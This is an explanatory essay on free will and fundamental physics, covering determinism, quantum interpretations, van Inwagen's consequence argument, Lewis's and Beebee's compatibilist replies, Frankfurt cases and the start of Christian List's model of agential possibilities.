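# Free will and fundamental physics, and the claim that elementary particles have a share of it

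## What free will, determinism and indeterminism mean, and what physics says about them

Free will is the control over their actions that a person needs to deserve praise or blame for them. Levy (2024), in *Free Will*, gives roughly this as the usual definition, but notes that philosophers still argue about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) describes two features that people tend to have in mind when they call an action "up to" somebody. One is the ability to do otherwise, meaning that the person could have acted differently at the time. The other is that the person was the source of the action.

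The traditional problem is that such control seems impossible both in a world without chance and in a world with it. Suppose a woman accepts a job. If the laws of nature and the state of the world a thousand years ago already fixed that she would accept, it is hard to see how accepting was up to her, since she had no say over the laws or anything that happened before her birth. Now suppose that nothing before the moment of choice settled whether she would accept. If the world could go back to the instant before and run forward again, she might refuse, even with her character, her reasons and everything else exactly as they were. The difference between the two runs looks like luck, and luck is not up to her either. Von Wachter (2003) tries to solve this dilemma in *Free Agents as Cause*, and much of the literature on free will consists of attempts to show that one half of it is mistaken.

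Physics bears on the problem of free will because it might show whether the world is deterministic or indeterministic. It has also led the mathematicians John Conway and Simon Kochen to argue that if experimenters are free in a certain sense, then so are the elementary particles they measure. Some philosophers hold that particles are themselves agents.

### Determinism

Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, with the laws of nature, fixes its state at every other time. The philosopher John Earman gave this a precise form in 1986, which Wüthrich, in *Can the world be shown to be indeterministic after all?*, adopts. Consider all the physically possible worlds, that is, all the complete histories that obey the laws of the actual world. A world W is deterministic if and only if every physically possible world W′ that agrees with W at any time agrees with it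 at all times. Writing W(t) for the complete state of W at time t, the condition on each W′ is:

if W(t) = W′(t) for some t, then W(t) = W′(t) for every t.

If one draws each history that the laws allow as a line, a deterministic world's line never touches any other. Indeterminism, the denial of determinism, means that the same past and laws allow more than one future. Earman similarly defines a theory as deterministic if, given a description of the state at any one time, one could in principle use the theory to deduce the state at any other time.

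The state in the definition has to be the state of everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* gives the example of a woman who stays outdoors a little longer because a bright star has caught her eye. The state of the solar system a month earlier did not fix that she would stay, because the starlight had not yet reached the solar system. A state that did fix it would have to cover a sphere one light-month in radius, and a state that fixes the entire future has to cover all of space. The definition also gives no priority to the past. In the deterministic theories that physicists know best, later states fix earlier ones just as earlier states fix later ones.

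Halvorson, Manchak and Weatherall (2026), in *Deterministic Theories*, object that nobody has made clear what it means for two worlds to "agree". For example, two worlds might differ only in that two exactly alike particles, one to the left of the other, have changed places. Philosophers differ on whether these worlds agree, and whether determinism holds can depend on the answer. Halvorson and his co-authors would rather treat determinism as a mathematical property of theories, which a mathematician can check once a theory is stated exactly. The dispute seems to matter little for free will, because swapping two identical particles makes no difference to what anybody does.

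Determinism is different from predictability, though Pierre-Simon Laplace's picture of an intelligence calculating the whole future makes them easy to confuse. On a frictionless billiard table with a round obstacle in the middle, Newton's laws fix the path of the ball. But each bounce off the obstacle magnifies any small difference in the starting direction, so two balls that start in almost the same direction are on very different paths after several bounces. Nobody who measures the start with finite precision can predict the ball's path for long. Conversely, physicists can predict very accurately how much of a lump of radium will decay in a year, even if each atom decays by chance.

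This raises the possibility that no observation could distinguish deterministic chaos from real randomness. The philosopher Patrick Suppes drew that conclusion in 1993 from a theorem by Donald Ornstein, which shows that some processes fit both a deterministic and a random description however many observations one makes. John Winnie replied that the two descriptions are not equivalent, because the deterministic one contains fine detail that the random one lacks, and a better measurement can in principle reveal it. For example, the billiard ball's movements look random if one records only which quarter of the table it is in every thirty seconds, but not if one records its position to within two centimetres ten times a second. Wüthrich agrees with Winnie as far as classical physics is concerned. Charlotte Werndl disagrees, pointing out that someone who does not know which description is correct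 also does not know whether there is a limit to how fine measurements can get.

Philosophers of physics also leave causation out of the definition of determinism. An everyday cause is enough for its effect only if nothing interferes. The start of a football match on television may send a man to the fridge for a beer, unless the phone rings with bad news. The list of exceptions is endless, and could even include his deciding against the beer. Causes of this sort, such as his being thirsty or having enjoyed it last Saturday, also look more like his reasons than like a threat to his freedom. Earman's definition captures a far more threatening relation, in which the state of the world in 1900, together with exceptionless laws, would be enough to settle what he does.

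Indeterminism is a weak claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on determinism describes an imaginary world whose laws are deterministic except that about once in a thousand years, within a region a thousand light-years in radius, a particle springs into existence. Determinism is false in that world, but the worry about free action is unchanged. Anyone who thinks freedom needs indeterminism therefore needs it to occur in the right place, presumably in or near the making of decisions.

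### Three positions on free will

Compatibilism is the view that people could have free will even if determinism were true. Compatibilists need not think that determinism is true, although many until the mid-twentieth century held that free will requires it. Libertarianism, which is unrelated to the political doctrine, is the view that free will exists and requires indeterminism. Libertarians therefore have to explain how a choice that nothing settled in advance differs from an accident.

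Free will scepticism is the view that people lack the control that moral responsibility requires, whether or not determinism is true. Hard determinism, an older and related view, holds that determinism is true and rules out free will. According to PhilPapers' *Free Will Skepticism*, more recent sceptics believe both that determinism would rule out free will and that indeterminism would make action too much a matter of chance.

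Galen Strawson's argument for scepticism about free will doesn't depend on physics. He argues that how a person acts depends on how she is, mentally speaking. To be ultimately responsible for the act, she must be responsible for being that way, and so must have chosen to be that way, for reasons. But then she must also have chosen to be someone whom those reasons would move, which requires an earlier choice made for other reasons, and so on without end. Nobody can complete an endless series of choices, so nobody is ultimately responsible for what they do. Alfred Mele objects that freedom belongs primarily to actions, and only derivatively to the character behind them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on free will accepts Mele's point but still finds some force in Strawson's worry. If a person's control lies in the workings of her reasons, as some theories hold, it is still fair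 to ask how she came to have those reasons, and the complete answer may lie outside her.

Most philosophers are compatibilists. In the 2020 survey by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, 1,758 people answered the question on free will. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 59.2% accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 18.8% libertarianism and 11.2% the view that there is no free will, while 4.6% were undecided. These figures include people who endorsed more than one answer. PhilPapers warns against comparing them with the 2009 results, because the two surveys covered different populations, but it also offers a like-for-like comparison, in which compatibilism rose from 59.1% to 62.8%, libertarianism fell from 13.8% to 12.8% and the denial of free will fell from 12.2% to 10.0%. These figures don't measure philosophers' views on physics, since a compatibilist can be indifferent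 to whether determinism is true.

### Classical physics and relativity

Newtonian mechanics is the theory that inspired Laplace, and most people take it to be perfectly deterministic. It is not quite. In 2003 John Norton described a ball at rest on the very top of a frictionless dome. For a suitable shape of dome, and in suitable units, Newton's second law for the ball's distance r from the top becomes

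d²r/dt² = √r.

In one solution, r = 0 forever and the ball stays put. In another, the ball stays put until some moment T and then slides off, with r = (t − T)⁴/144 from then on. T can be any time and the ball can leave in any direction, and its earlier state determines neither. David Malament and others have questioned whether the dome counts as a proper Newtonian system. Determinism can also fail because Newton's theory has no speed limit. Zhihong Xia proved in 1992 that gravity among only five bodies can throw an object out to infinity in a finite time. Newton's laws work equally well backwards in time, so they also allow an object to arrive from infinity with nothing in the earlier state of the world that determines its arrival.

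Special relativity rules out such arrivals because nothing in it travels faster than light, and it is the theory that fits determinism best. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, fits it less well. Some of its solutions contain naked singularities, places where the equations break down and from which, as far as the theory goes, anything might emerge. Physicists have tried to prove that collapsing stars never produce them, but they have not yet found a general proof.

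These examples are remote from human decisions, but they show that determinism is a substantial assumption even in classical physics.

Relativity also complicates the phrase "at one time". Two events are spacelike separated if light could not travel from one to the other in the time between them. Suppose Alice and Bob work in laboratories three kilometres apart, a distance that light covers in ten microseconds, and Bob makes a measurement one microsecond after Alice makes hers. No signal could have told him what she did. Observers can also disagree about who measured first, because a traveller moving from Alice towards Bob at more than a tenth of the speed of light would find that Bob did. Hoefer (2023), in *Notes to Causal Determinism*, remarks that relativity undermines the traditional idea of a present that does not depend on the observer.

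### Quantum states, measurement and entanglement

A quantum state is the mathematical description that quantum mechanics gives of a system, and from it a physicist calculates the probability of each result of any measurement. An electron's spin is the simplest case. The experimenter picks a direction, and a measurement along it has only two possible results, "up" and "down". The direction is the setting of the measurement, and the result is its outcome. With respect to one direction, the state of the spin has the form

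a × (up) + b × (down),

where a and b are complex numbers and |a|² + |b|² = 1. The Born rule, which the physicist Max Born proposed in 1926, makes the probability of each outcome the square of the size of its number. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.8, the experimenter has a 36% chance of "up" and a 64% chance of "down". If she gets "up" and at once measures again in the same direction, she gets "up" again. For that reason textbooks replace the old state with plain "up" after the measurement, a change that physicists call collapse.

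Particles are entangled when they have one joint state that does not divide into a separate state for each. Physicists can prepare two electrons in the state

[(up)(down) − (down)(up)] / √2

and send one to Alice and the other to Bob. Each of them gets "up" half the time, whatever direction they choose. But if they choose the same direction, their outcomes are always opposite, at any distance. If their directions differ by an angle θ, the outcomes are opposite with probability cos²(θ/2), which is three-quarters at 60 degrees and one half at 90. Alice cannot use this to send Bob a message, since his outcomes taken by themselves show the same even split whatever she does. Nor is it easy to say that her outcome brought about his. When the measurements are spacelike separated, some observers will find that his came first.

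### Which quantum theories are deterministic

The Born rule gives only probabilities, which could reflect either a chancy world or a lack of information about a deterministic one. These probabilities are the main reason for the common belief that quantum mechanics has refuted determinism, but determining which they reflect requires an account of what happens during a measurement. Between measurements, the state changes smoothly according to the Schrödinger equation, which physicists normally take to be deterministic. If the same equation is applied to the measuring device, it gives a joint state that contains both outcomes, yet the experimenter sees only one. This is the measurement problem, and the main theories deal with it in different ways.

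| Theory | What happens in a measurement | Deterministic? |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook collapse | The state jumps at random to one outcome, with Born-rule probabilities | No |
| Spontaneous collapse (GRW) | Collapses happen at random all the time, and a large device undergoes one almost at once | No |
| Bohmian mechanics | Particles always have exact positions, and these, with the quantum state, fix the outcome | Yes |
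| Many worlds | The state never collapses, and every outcome occurs in a branch of its own | Yes |

The textbook account is weak because its fundamental law changes whenever somebody makes a "measurement", a word with no exact physical meaning. In 1986 GianCarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber proposed a theory, called GRW after their initials, in which collapses happen at random and don't depend on measurement. A single particle collapses about once in a few hundred million years. A visible object contains so many entangled particles that one of them collapses within a tiny fraction of a second, which makes the rest collapse too. GRW's predictions differ slightly from those of ordinary quantum mechanics, so experiments could in principle detect these collapses.

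David Bohm's theory of 1952 is the standard counterexample to the claim that quantum mechanics must be indeterministic. It adds hidden variables, which are supposed properties that the standard quantum description leaves out and that help to fix measurement outcomes. In Bohm's theory, these are the particles' positions. An additional law, the guidance equation, determines how the particles move, given the quantum state and their starting positions. If those starting positions have a certain statistical spread, the theory's predictions match those of the textbook account exactly, so no experiment on this kind of system could decide between the two. The probabilities given by the Born rule then reflect only the experimenter's ignorance of the positions. A serious limitation, pressed by David Wallace, is that Bohm's theory does not yet offer a replacement for the quantum field theories that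 physicists use for high-energy particles. John Bell's extension of it to such theories is indeterministic.

Both deterministic entries in the table need a further qualification. The Schrödinger equation picks out a single future only if the Hamiltonian, the mathematical object that represents a system's energy, meets a technical condition (essential self-adjointness). Where the condition fails, there are several ways to complete the Hamiltonian, each leading to a different future. Earman counts such cases as failures of determinism. Wüthrich thinks a theory might still qualify as deterministic if there were good physical grounds for choosing one completion, and notes that physicists usually assume the condition holds.

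The success of quantum mechanics therefore does not by itself settle whether the world is deterministic. Experiments confirm the Born rule's probabilities, but both deterministic and indeterministic theories can account for these, which is part of why Wüthrich regards the question as still open. Libertarians cannot simply cite quantum physics as evidence of the indeterminism that free choices are supposed to need, nor can hard determinists still rely on Newtonian physics to support determinism.

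## The argument that determinism leaves no choice, and the compatibilist replies

The best-known argument that determinism would rule out free choice is the consequence argument, which the philosopher Peter van Inwagen set out in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). He argues that nobody has any say over the laws of nature or the remote past. If determinism is true, everything people do now follows from those two things, so nobody has any say over that either.

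The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) notes that most philosophers on both sides of the debate reject the idea that determinism gives people a fate they will meet whatever they choose. In a deterministic world, a woman may raise her hand because she chose to, and she would normally have kept it down if she had chosen differently. Van Inwagen can accept this and still conclude that she could not have chosen differently.

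### The formal argument

The third of van Inwagen's three formal versions uses an operator, N. "Np" means "p, and no one has or ever had a choice about p". The other symbols are standard: □p means that p is logically necessary, & means "and", and p → q means "if p, then q", which is false only when p is true and q is false. Van Inwagen adopts two rules for N:

- Alpha: from □p, infer Np.
- Beta: from Np and N(p → q), infer Nq.

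Few philosophers dispute alpha, which says that nobody has a choice about what is logically necessary. Van Inwagen supports beta with the example of an exploding sun. If nobody has a choice about whether the sun explodes, and nobody has a choice about whether life on earth ends if it does, then nobody has a choice about whether life on earth ends.

Let H be a complete description of the world at some time before there were any people, and let L be all the laws of nature. Let P be any truth, for example that the philosopher David Lewis kept his hand down during a vote at a department meeting. The argument then has seven lines:

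1. □((H & L) → P). This is determinism: the past and the laws together logically imply P.
2. □(H → (L → P)). This is equivalent to line 1.
3. N(H → (L → P)). This follows from line 2 by alpha.
4. NH. Premise: nobody has a choice about the remote past.
5. N(L → P). This follows from lines 3 and 4 by beta.
6. NL. Premise: nobody has a choice about the laws.
7. NP. This follows from lines 5 and 6 by beta.

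P can be any truth, so if determinism is true, nobody has ever had a choice about anything. The past and the laws are not logically necessary, and the two premises don't require them to be. But it seems that nobody could have made them different.

Rule Beta separates this argument from a well-known fallacy. Necessarily, if it will rain tomorrow, then it will rain tomorrow. The fallacy is to conclude from this, and from the fact that it will rain, that the rain is necessary. That conclusion would follow only if the premise that it will rain were necessary, as the conditional is. Van Inwagen's argument has a counterpart for both necessities, because N applies to H and L as well as to the conditional in line 3.

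Compatibilists at first argued against beta using a "conditional analysis" of ability, on which "she is able to do it" means "if she tried to do it, she would". On that reading both premises are true, since nobody who tried to alter the past or the laws would succeed. But the conclusion is false, because if Lewis had tried to raise his hand, it would have gone up. Incompatibilists replied that beta is more plausible than any such analysis. They could add that many compatibilists had already given up the simplest analyses because of counterexamples.

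### The coin that nobody tossed

Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a more damaging problem in 1996, which does not rely on any compatibilist account of ability. They first showed that alpha and beta together imply a third rule, agglomeration, which allows N(p & q) to be inferred from Np and Nq. It is a logical truth that p → (q → (p & q)), so by alpha nobody has a choice about it. From this and Np, beta gives N(q → (p & q)). From that and Nq, beta gives N(p & q).

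Suppose that somebody could have tossed a fair coin, but nobody did. Let p be "the coin does not land heads" and q be "the coin does not land tails". Both are true because the coin was not tossed. Nobody could have made sure that it landed heads, so it seems that nobody had a choice about p, and the same goes for tails and q. But somebody did have a choice about p and q together, because a toss would have made one of them false. Agglomeration therefore fails. Since alpha seems safe, beta must be invalid, as van Inwagen conceded in 2000.

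*Revisiting McKay and Johnson's counterexample to (β)* (2022) argues that the counterexample works only on one interpretation of "no choice about", and only if one denies conditional excluded middle. Applied to the coin, this principle means that either "if someone had tossed it, it would have landed heads" or "if someone had tossed it, it would not have landed heads" is true, even though nobody could know which. If the first is true, somebody could have done something that would have made p false, so it is no longer clear that nobody had a choice about p. Beta is valid on Robert Stalnaker's theory of conditionals, which, unlike Lewis's, includes the principle.

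In any case, incompatibilists can repair the argument. Van Inwagen's own repair changes the operator. N\*p means that p is true and that nobody could ever have done anything such that, if they had done it, p *might* have been false. The coin is then harmless, because if somebody had tossed it, it might have landed heads, and so N\*p is false from the start. Alicia Finch and Ted Warfield's repair of 1998 keeps N and replaces beta with a more cautious rule:

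- Beta 2: from Np and □(p → q), infer Nq.

The argument now has three lines: nobody has a choice about H & L; necessarily, if H & L, then P; so nobody has a choice about P. It assumes from the start that nobody has a choice about the past and the laws taken together, so it doesn't have to combine two separate claims about what people have no choice about, which is the step the coin example called into question. This assumption is very plausible, and most of the remaining dispute is about whether it is true.

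### Lewis's reply

In *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981), Lewis treated the consequence argument as an attempt to reduce compatibilism to absurdity. The argument supposes that determinism is true, and that Lewis kept his hand down but was able to raise it. The remote past and the laws of nature together imply that his hand stayed down. If he had raised it, either the remote past or the laws would have been different. So he must have had the power to change the past or the laws, which is absurd.

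Lewis agrees that a law would have been broken if he had raised his hand, but denies that he would have broken it. He accepts the weak thesis, that he was able to do something that would have required a law to be broken. He rejects the strong thesis, that he was able to break a law by an act that either was a law-breaking event itself or caused one, and he compares that power to bending spoons with the mind.

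The distinction depends on Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened. For Lewis, "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true if B happens in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which A happens. The most important criterion for similarity is avoiding large, widespread violations of our laws of nature. The second is matching our history exactly for as long as possible, and the third is avoiding small, local violations. Approximate resemblance counts for little or nothing.

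Helen Beebee's *Local Miracle Compatibilism* (2003) illustrates the ranking with an example. Beebee is sitting at her desk, where she will in fact stay for half an hour, and she asks what would have happened if she had been at the pub in ten minutes. In one possible world, she sits at her desk until the last tenth of a second, then vanishes and reappears in the pub doorway. In another, a few extra neurons fire after five minutes, she suddenly wants a beer, and she walks to the pub. The first world matches ours for almost five minutes longer but requires an enormous miracle, so the second is more similar to ours. "Miracle" here means an event that breaks *our* laws. No event breaks the laws of the world in which it happens, because a broken law would not be a law there.

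The closest world in which Lewis raises his hand has exactly the same past as ours until shortly before he decides. Then a tiny miracle occurs, perhaps in his brain, and everything after that, including the movement of his hand, obeys our laws. But if he threw a stone faster than light, the stone's flight would itself break a law. So would the effects of a machine he built to make particles violate the conservation of angular momentum. Lewis can therefore say that he is able to raise his hand but not to do either of these things.

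The consequence argument therefore relies on an ambiguous premise, that "nobody has a choice about the laws". If this means that nobody can do anything that would be or cause a law-breaking event, the premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. If it means that nobody can do anything that would require a law to have been broken, the conclusion follows, but a compatibilist has no reason to accept the premise. The mathematical physicist Klaas Landsman later applied Lewis's reply to the free will theorem.

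Van Inwagen's defence of the premise doesn't remove the ambiguity. He imagines a bureaucrat who tells an engineer to build a spaceship that travels faster than light. When the engineer replies that this is against the laws of nature, the bureaucrat tells him to work harder. The demand is ridiculous because the ship's flight would itself break a law. John Martin Fischer argued in *Freedom and Miracles* (1988) that narrower principles, which do not support incompatibilism, can account for examples like this.

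A compatibilist can also keep the laws as they are and let the past vary. On this "backtracking" view, if Lewis had raised his hand, history would have been at least slightly different all the way back to the Big Bang. Backtrackers claim that Lewis had the ability to raise his hand but would have used it only if the past had been different, without claiming that he could have *caused* a different Big Bang. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with the ordinary fact that people's success in using their abilities always depends partly on circumstances outside their control.

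Lewis's distinction shows that compatibilists need not believe in magical powers, but it doesn't show that he was able to raise his hand. He assumes that he had this ordinary ability and defends the assumption against a charge of absurdity. It is natural to think that people can do only what is possible given the actual past and laws, and anyone who thinks so will reject both the weak thesis and the strong one.

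### Beebee's objection and Pendergraft's defence

Beebee thinks that Lewis has no right to accept the weak thesis while rejecting the strong one. She imagines herself at an auction for a house. A rival has just bid slightly more than the limit she had set, the hammer is about to fall, and she decides not to raise her hand. According to Lewis, she was able to raise it, and the small miracle this required would not have been an act of hers. Beebee sees no reason why the miracle could not have been her *decision* to raise her hand. A decision is an event, and the closest world may be one that matches ours exactly until she decides to bid. In that case her decision would itself break a law, and if she was able to make it, she was able to break a law.

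Lewis's definition of a law-breaking event hides the difficulty, because it counts an event as breaking a law only if no world that obeys the law could contain it. A stone flying faster than light meets this definition, while a decision to bid for a house does not. But neither does Beebee's arrival at the pub, even when she gets there by vanishing from her desk, since people arrive at pubs all the time without breaking any laws. On a better definition, an event breaks a law if the law rules it out given what was happening around it just beforehand, so even an ordinary decision can break a law.

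Beebee considers several ways out for Lewis. He could insist that another change must always come before the decision, because the decision was absent from actual history. But that change was absent too, so it would need an earlier one, and so on forever. He could say that there are many equally small ways for history to diverge, only some of which begin with a decision. But he admits that in some possible worlds there would be a single smallest miracle. He could also follow a proposal by Michael Smith and say that people are able to do only what they do in worlds very similar to ours. But this doesn't help, because a world whose miracle is her decision to bid need be no less similar to ours than one whose miracle is a neuron firing just before.

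A compatibilist might simply accept that people can break a law in this way, since deciding to bid a little more is far less strange than bending spoons by willpower. Beebee objects that whether somebody has the power to break the laws of nature would then be a matter of luck, depending on where the smallest miracle would fall. She thinks that if laws limit what people can do at all, they do so because of what a law is, not because of such details.

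In *The Explanatory Power of Local Miracle Compatibilism*, Pendergraft (2011) defends Lewis's position against a different critic, Carl Ginet. Ginet describes a woman who has taken a drug that puts her nervous system into a certain state. Given the laws of nature, anyone in that state will be unconscious for at least thirty seconds, so she cannot raise her arm five seconds later. The rule that nobody can perform a law-breaking act does not explain why, at least on Lewis's definition, because raising her arm would contradict the laws only in combination with the state she is in. Ginet concludes that in such cases people rely on the stronger rule that nobody can do anything that would require a law to be broken, and that rule supports incompatibilism.

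Pendergraft replies that Lewis meant his rule to answer the charge that compatibilists believe in fantastic powers, not to explain every inability. He explains the drugged woman's inability with an account of the word "can". He thinks even a simple account is enough, such as that a person can do something if she would do it if she chose to, and if nothing prevents her from choosing to. Unconsciousness prevents the woman from choosing. He also uses an argument from Peter Graham against Ginet. Suppose that a random event in the unconscious woman's brain could wake her in time to raise her arm, but the event does not happen. She still seems unable to raise her arm, although neither the past nor the laws rule it out. Incompatibilists therefore also need an account of "can" that goes beyond the laws.

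Pendergraft admits that this simple account is vague about what counts as preventing a choice, and that incompatibilists will say that determinism itself prevents people from choosing otherwise. So his defence answers Ginet's objection without giving an independent reason to be a compatibilist. It also does not answer the auction case, though it suggests where an answer might lie. In her 2018 talk *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, Beebee sided with Lewis against van Inwagen's claim that free action in a deterministic world would require the ability to perform miracles. But she held that Lewis's view of laws leaves him unable to rule out such an ability, and she proposed a broadly conditional account of ability as the remedy. Lewis was working on an account of ability when he died in 2001. As Beebee, Svedberg and Whittle explain in *Nihil Obstat*, he wrote in his notes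 that a person is able to do something if and only if there is no obstacle to it, where an obstacle is something that would robustly prevent it.

### If laws only summarise what happens

Beebee traces Lewis's trouble to a disagreement about what laws of nature are. On the necessitarian view, laws make things happen as they do. This would explain why nobody could break a law, but it is then hard to see how anybody could do something that required one to be broken. On the Humean view, named after David Hume and held by Lewis, laws are only regularities in what happens. An act that would require the regularities to be different is then no problem, but there is also no reason to treat decisions as a special case. Beebee thinks the Humean view supports only half of Lewis's position.

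Beebee and Mele, in *Humean Compatibilism* (2002), work out what follows if a compatibilist fully accepts the Humean view. They imagine that the world has ended. Sam, a scribe, has written down everything that ever happened, and Pat, an expert on patterns, looks for regularities in the list. She finds that a few of them, together with a description of the early universe, imply everything else on the list. A Humean would say that she has discovered the laws and that the world was deterministic. In the most popular version of the view, from Frank Ramsey and Lewis, the laws are the generalisations that belong to every true system with the best balance of simplicity and strength. The laws therefore depend on the whole list, including its final entries.

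Suppose Fred, who lived in that world, had toast for breakfast one morning. The night before, it was already true that he would have toast, but a mere truth about the future doesn't take away his ability to skip breakfast. On the Humean view, the laws are partly made up of such truths and summarise facts that include Fred's toast, so they limit him no more than the fact about the toast does. If he had skipped breakfast, the list would have been different, and so would the laws. For a Humean, then, it is partly up to Fred what the laws are, and premise NL is false.

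Determinism is still true in Fred's world, because it requires only that the past and the laws logically imply the future. But for a Humean, this implication holds because the laws already contain information about the future. On a necessitarian view such as David Armstrong's, a law is a real connection between properties that exists as soon as they are instantiated. The law was in place long before Fred was born, so holding the past fixed means holding the law fixed too.

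This reply is simpler than Lewis's, but it gives Fred implausible abilities. If the laws don't limit his ability to skip breakfast, they also don't limit his ability to move his arm faster than light or leap over Manchester Town Hall. Beebee and Mele accept that he has these abilities in a very thin sense, namely that the past and the rules of logic don't rule them out. They then define a stronger sense, in which Fred is able to make a simple movement if he can decide to make it and would succeed if he did. In the closest world where he decides to raise his arm, one small miracle occurs and his arm goes up. In the closest world where he decides to raise it faster than light, one small miracle also occurs, but he fails because success would need a second. This restores the common-sense distinction between what Fred can and can't do, but it relies on the conditional account of ability that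 incompatibilists have long rejected.

Humean compatibilists also face the problem of luck, which is usually raised against libertarians. Suppose Barney decides to steal his neighbour's cake. On the Humean account, he could have done otherwise only if there is a possible world with exactly the same past in which he decides to do something else, such as go bowling. His character and reasons don't explain the difference between the two worlds, and neither do the laws if they depend on what Barney decides. Ordinary compatibilists avoid this problem because they don't require that the same past could have led to a different decision.

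Humean compatibilism also depends on the view that laws only describe what happens, and Beebee and Mele don't argue for that view. The reply will persuade people who already hold it. But the reply implies that the laws are up to Fred, and people who think that laws somehow govern what happens will see that as a reason to reject it.

### Frankfurt's case against alternatives

All of these replies assume that freedom requires the ability to do otherwise. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) attacked the principle that people are morally responsible only for acts they could have avoided, which had seemed obvious to both sides. If the principle is false, people might deserve praise and blame even if the consequence argument is sound.

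Frankfurt's idea is that something can make an act unavoidable without helping to cause it. He begins with a man who decides to do something for his own reasons, and who then receives a threat terrible enough to have made him do it anyway. If the man acts on his original reasons and not out of fear, the threat seems no excuse. But someone might object that he could still have defied the threat, so Frankfurt changes the example.

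Black wants Jones to perform a certain action, but prefers not to interfere unless he has to. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If he sees that Jones is going to decide against the action, he will make Jones decide for it, by a threat, by hypnosis or by manipulating his brain. Jones decides on his own to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. It seems that Jones could not have done otherwise. Yet he is surely just as responsible as he would have been without Black, because Black played no part in what happened. A machine or a natural force could take Black's place in the example.

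Frankfurt proposes a new principle, that a person is not responsible for what he did if he did it *only* because he could not have done otherwise. If determinism is true and means that nobody can do otherwise, then in a sense everybody acts as they do because they cannot do otherwise. But a person may also act as he does because he really wants to, and then, on Frankfurt's principle, he may still be responsible.

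Many critics argue that Jones does have alternatives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Black's power to take away Jones's ability to do otherwise doesn't show that Jones lacks that ability, since Black never uses the power. Others point out that Jones could at least have failed to make the decision *on his own*. The encyclopedia's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) follows Fischer in calling such alternatives "flickers of freedom". Fischer answers that they are too slight to matter. If things had gone the other way, Jones would have been Black's puppet, and it is hard to see how the possibility of becoming a puppet could make him responsible for what he actually did.

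The main objection concerns how Black knows when to step in. Frankfurt suggests that Jones's face might always twitch when he is about to choose one option and never when he is about to choose the other. Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet argue that any such sign leads to a dilemma. If the sign, or something that goes with it, determines what Jones will decide, a libertarian will not agree that he is responsible. If it doesn't, Jones can still decide the other way after Black has seen the sign and decided not to step in, so he has a substantial alternative. Either way, the example fails to show a person who is clearly responsible but has no alternatives.

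Fischer accepts, for the sake of argument, that Jones may not be responsible if the sign determines his decision. But he says Black is not what excuses Jones in that case. Black blocks every alternative without affecting what happens, so the lack of alternatives alone can't excuse Jones. Fischer would need a further argument to show that determinism is compatible with responsibility.

Derk Pereboom's reply is more ambitious because it tries to build an example without determinism. Joe is deciding whether to claim an illegal tax deduction. He would decide against it only if a strong moral reason occurred to him, and even then he might go ahead. Nothing determines whether such a reason will occur to him. A neuroscientist has secretly implanted a device that will make him claim the deduction if such a reason does occur to him. None does, and Joe decides to cheat while the device stays idle.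 He could have thought of a moral reason at any moment before he decided, so not having thought of one yet never settled what he would do. But he could not have decided to pay the tax, because the device would have stopped him first.

Joe does have a kind of alternative, since a moral reason might have struck him. But that would not have been a decision to pay, and he might have ignored the reason even without the device. Pereboom's example therefore seems to avoid both halves of the dilemma, though Ginet, Widerker and Stewart Goetz have all criticised it. Alfred Mele and David Robb give an example that doesn't rely on a prior sign. Black starts a process in Jones's brain that will produce the decision at a certain moment unless Jones makes the same decision on his own at that moment, which he does. But a brain in which every path but one has been closed off may be no different from a deterministic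 brain.

Even a successful example would not prove that responsibility is compatible with determinism. Black does nothing, but in a deterministic world the past and the laws are part of what actually leads people to act. Compatibilists who follow Frankfurt therefore need to say what makes people responsible. Fischer and Mark Ravizza answer that an action must come from a process that responds to reasons, so that Jones would have decided differently in at least some situations where he had better reasons to. Fischer calls this position semicompatibilism, the view that determinism doesn't rule out responsibility even though it may well rule out the ability to do otherwise.

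Van Inwagen also has an argument against this position that doesn't mention alternatives. Nobody is responsible for the remote past or the laws of nature. If a person isn't responsible for something, he isn't responsible for its inevitable consequences either. So if determinism is true, nobody is responsible for anything. Semicompatibilists have to deny that a lack of responsibility for something always extends to its inevitable consequences.

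### Which premise each position rejects

Anyone who thinks people are morally responsible for what they do has to reject either some part of the consequence argument or the principle that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise.

| Position | What it rejects |
|---|---|
| Conditional analysis of ability | Rule beta |
| Backtracking compatibilism | The premise about the past, if it means that nobody can do anything that would require a different past |
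| Lewis's compatibilism | The premise about the laws, if it means that nobody can do anything that would require a law to be broken |
| Humean compatibilism | The premise about the laws, because what the laws are is partly up to us |
| Semicompatibilism | The principle that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise |
| Libertarianism | Determinism |

Hard determinists accept all of these and conclude that nobody is responsible. *No Easy Compatibilism* says that denying either premise has a theoretical drawback, and discusses some recent attempts to avoid that choice, including Christian List's proposal that people can have several possible futures even if their particles have only one.

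## The view that people can have open choices even if their particles do not

The philosopher Christian List argues that the consequence argument goes wrong by applying a fact about particles to people. In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, List (2014) accepts that free will requires the ability to do otherwise. He holds that the other action must be possible unconditionally, and rejects the conditional analysis, on which "she could have done otherwise" means that she would have done otherwise if she had tried. A woman with a deep obsession may be psychologically incapable of trying to do anything else. Even if she would have succeeded had she tried, few people would say that she could have done otherwise.

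Determinism implies that only one future is physically possible. To conclude that nobody can do otherwise, an incompatibilist must also assume that if only one future is physically possible, then only one course of action is possible for the agent. List calls this the linking assumption and thinks it is false.

### A person at a fork

A toy model shows how people could have open choices even if their particles do not. Suppose the world has only four possible microstates, which are complete descriptions of every particle. Under a deterministic law of nature, microstate 1 always leads to 3, and 2 always leads to 4. In both 1 and 2, a woman is standing at a fork in a path, with the same beliefs, desires and surroundings. The two microstates differ only in the positions of a few molecules. In 3 she has gone left, and in 4 she has gone right.

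| History of the particles | History of the person |
|---|---|
| 1, then 3 | At the fork, then left |
| 2, then 4 | At the fork, then right |

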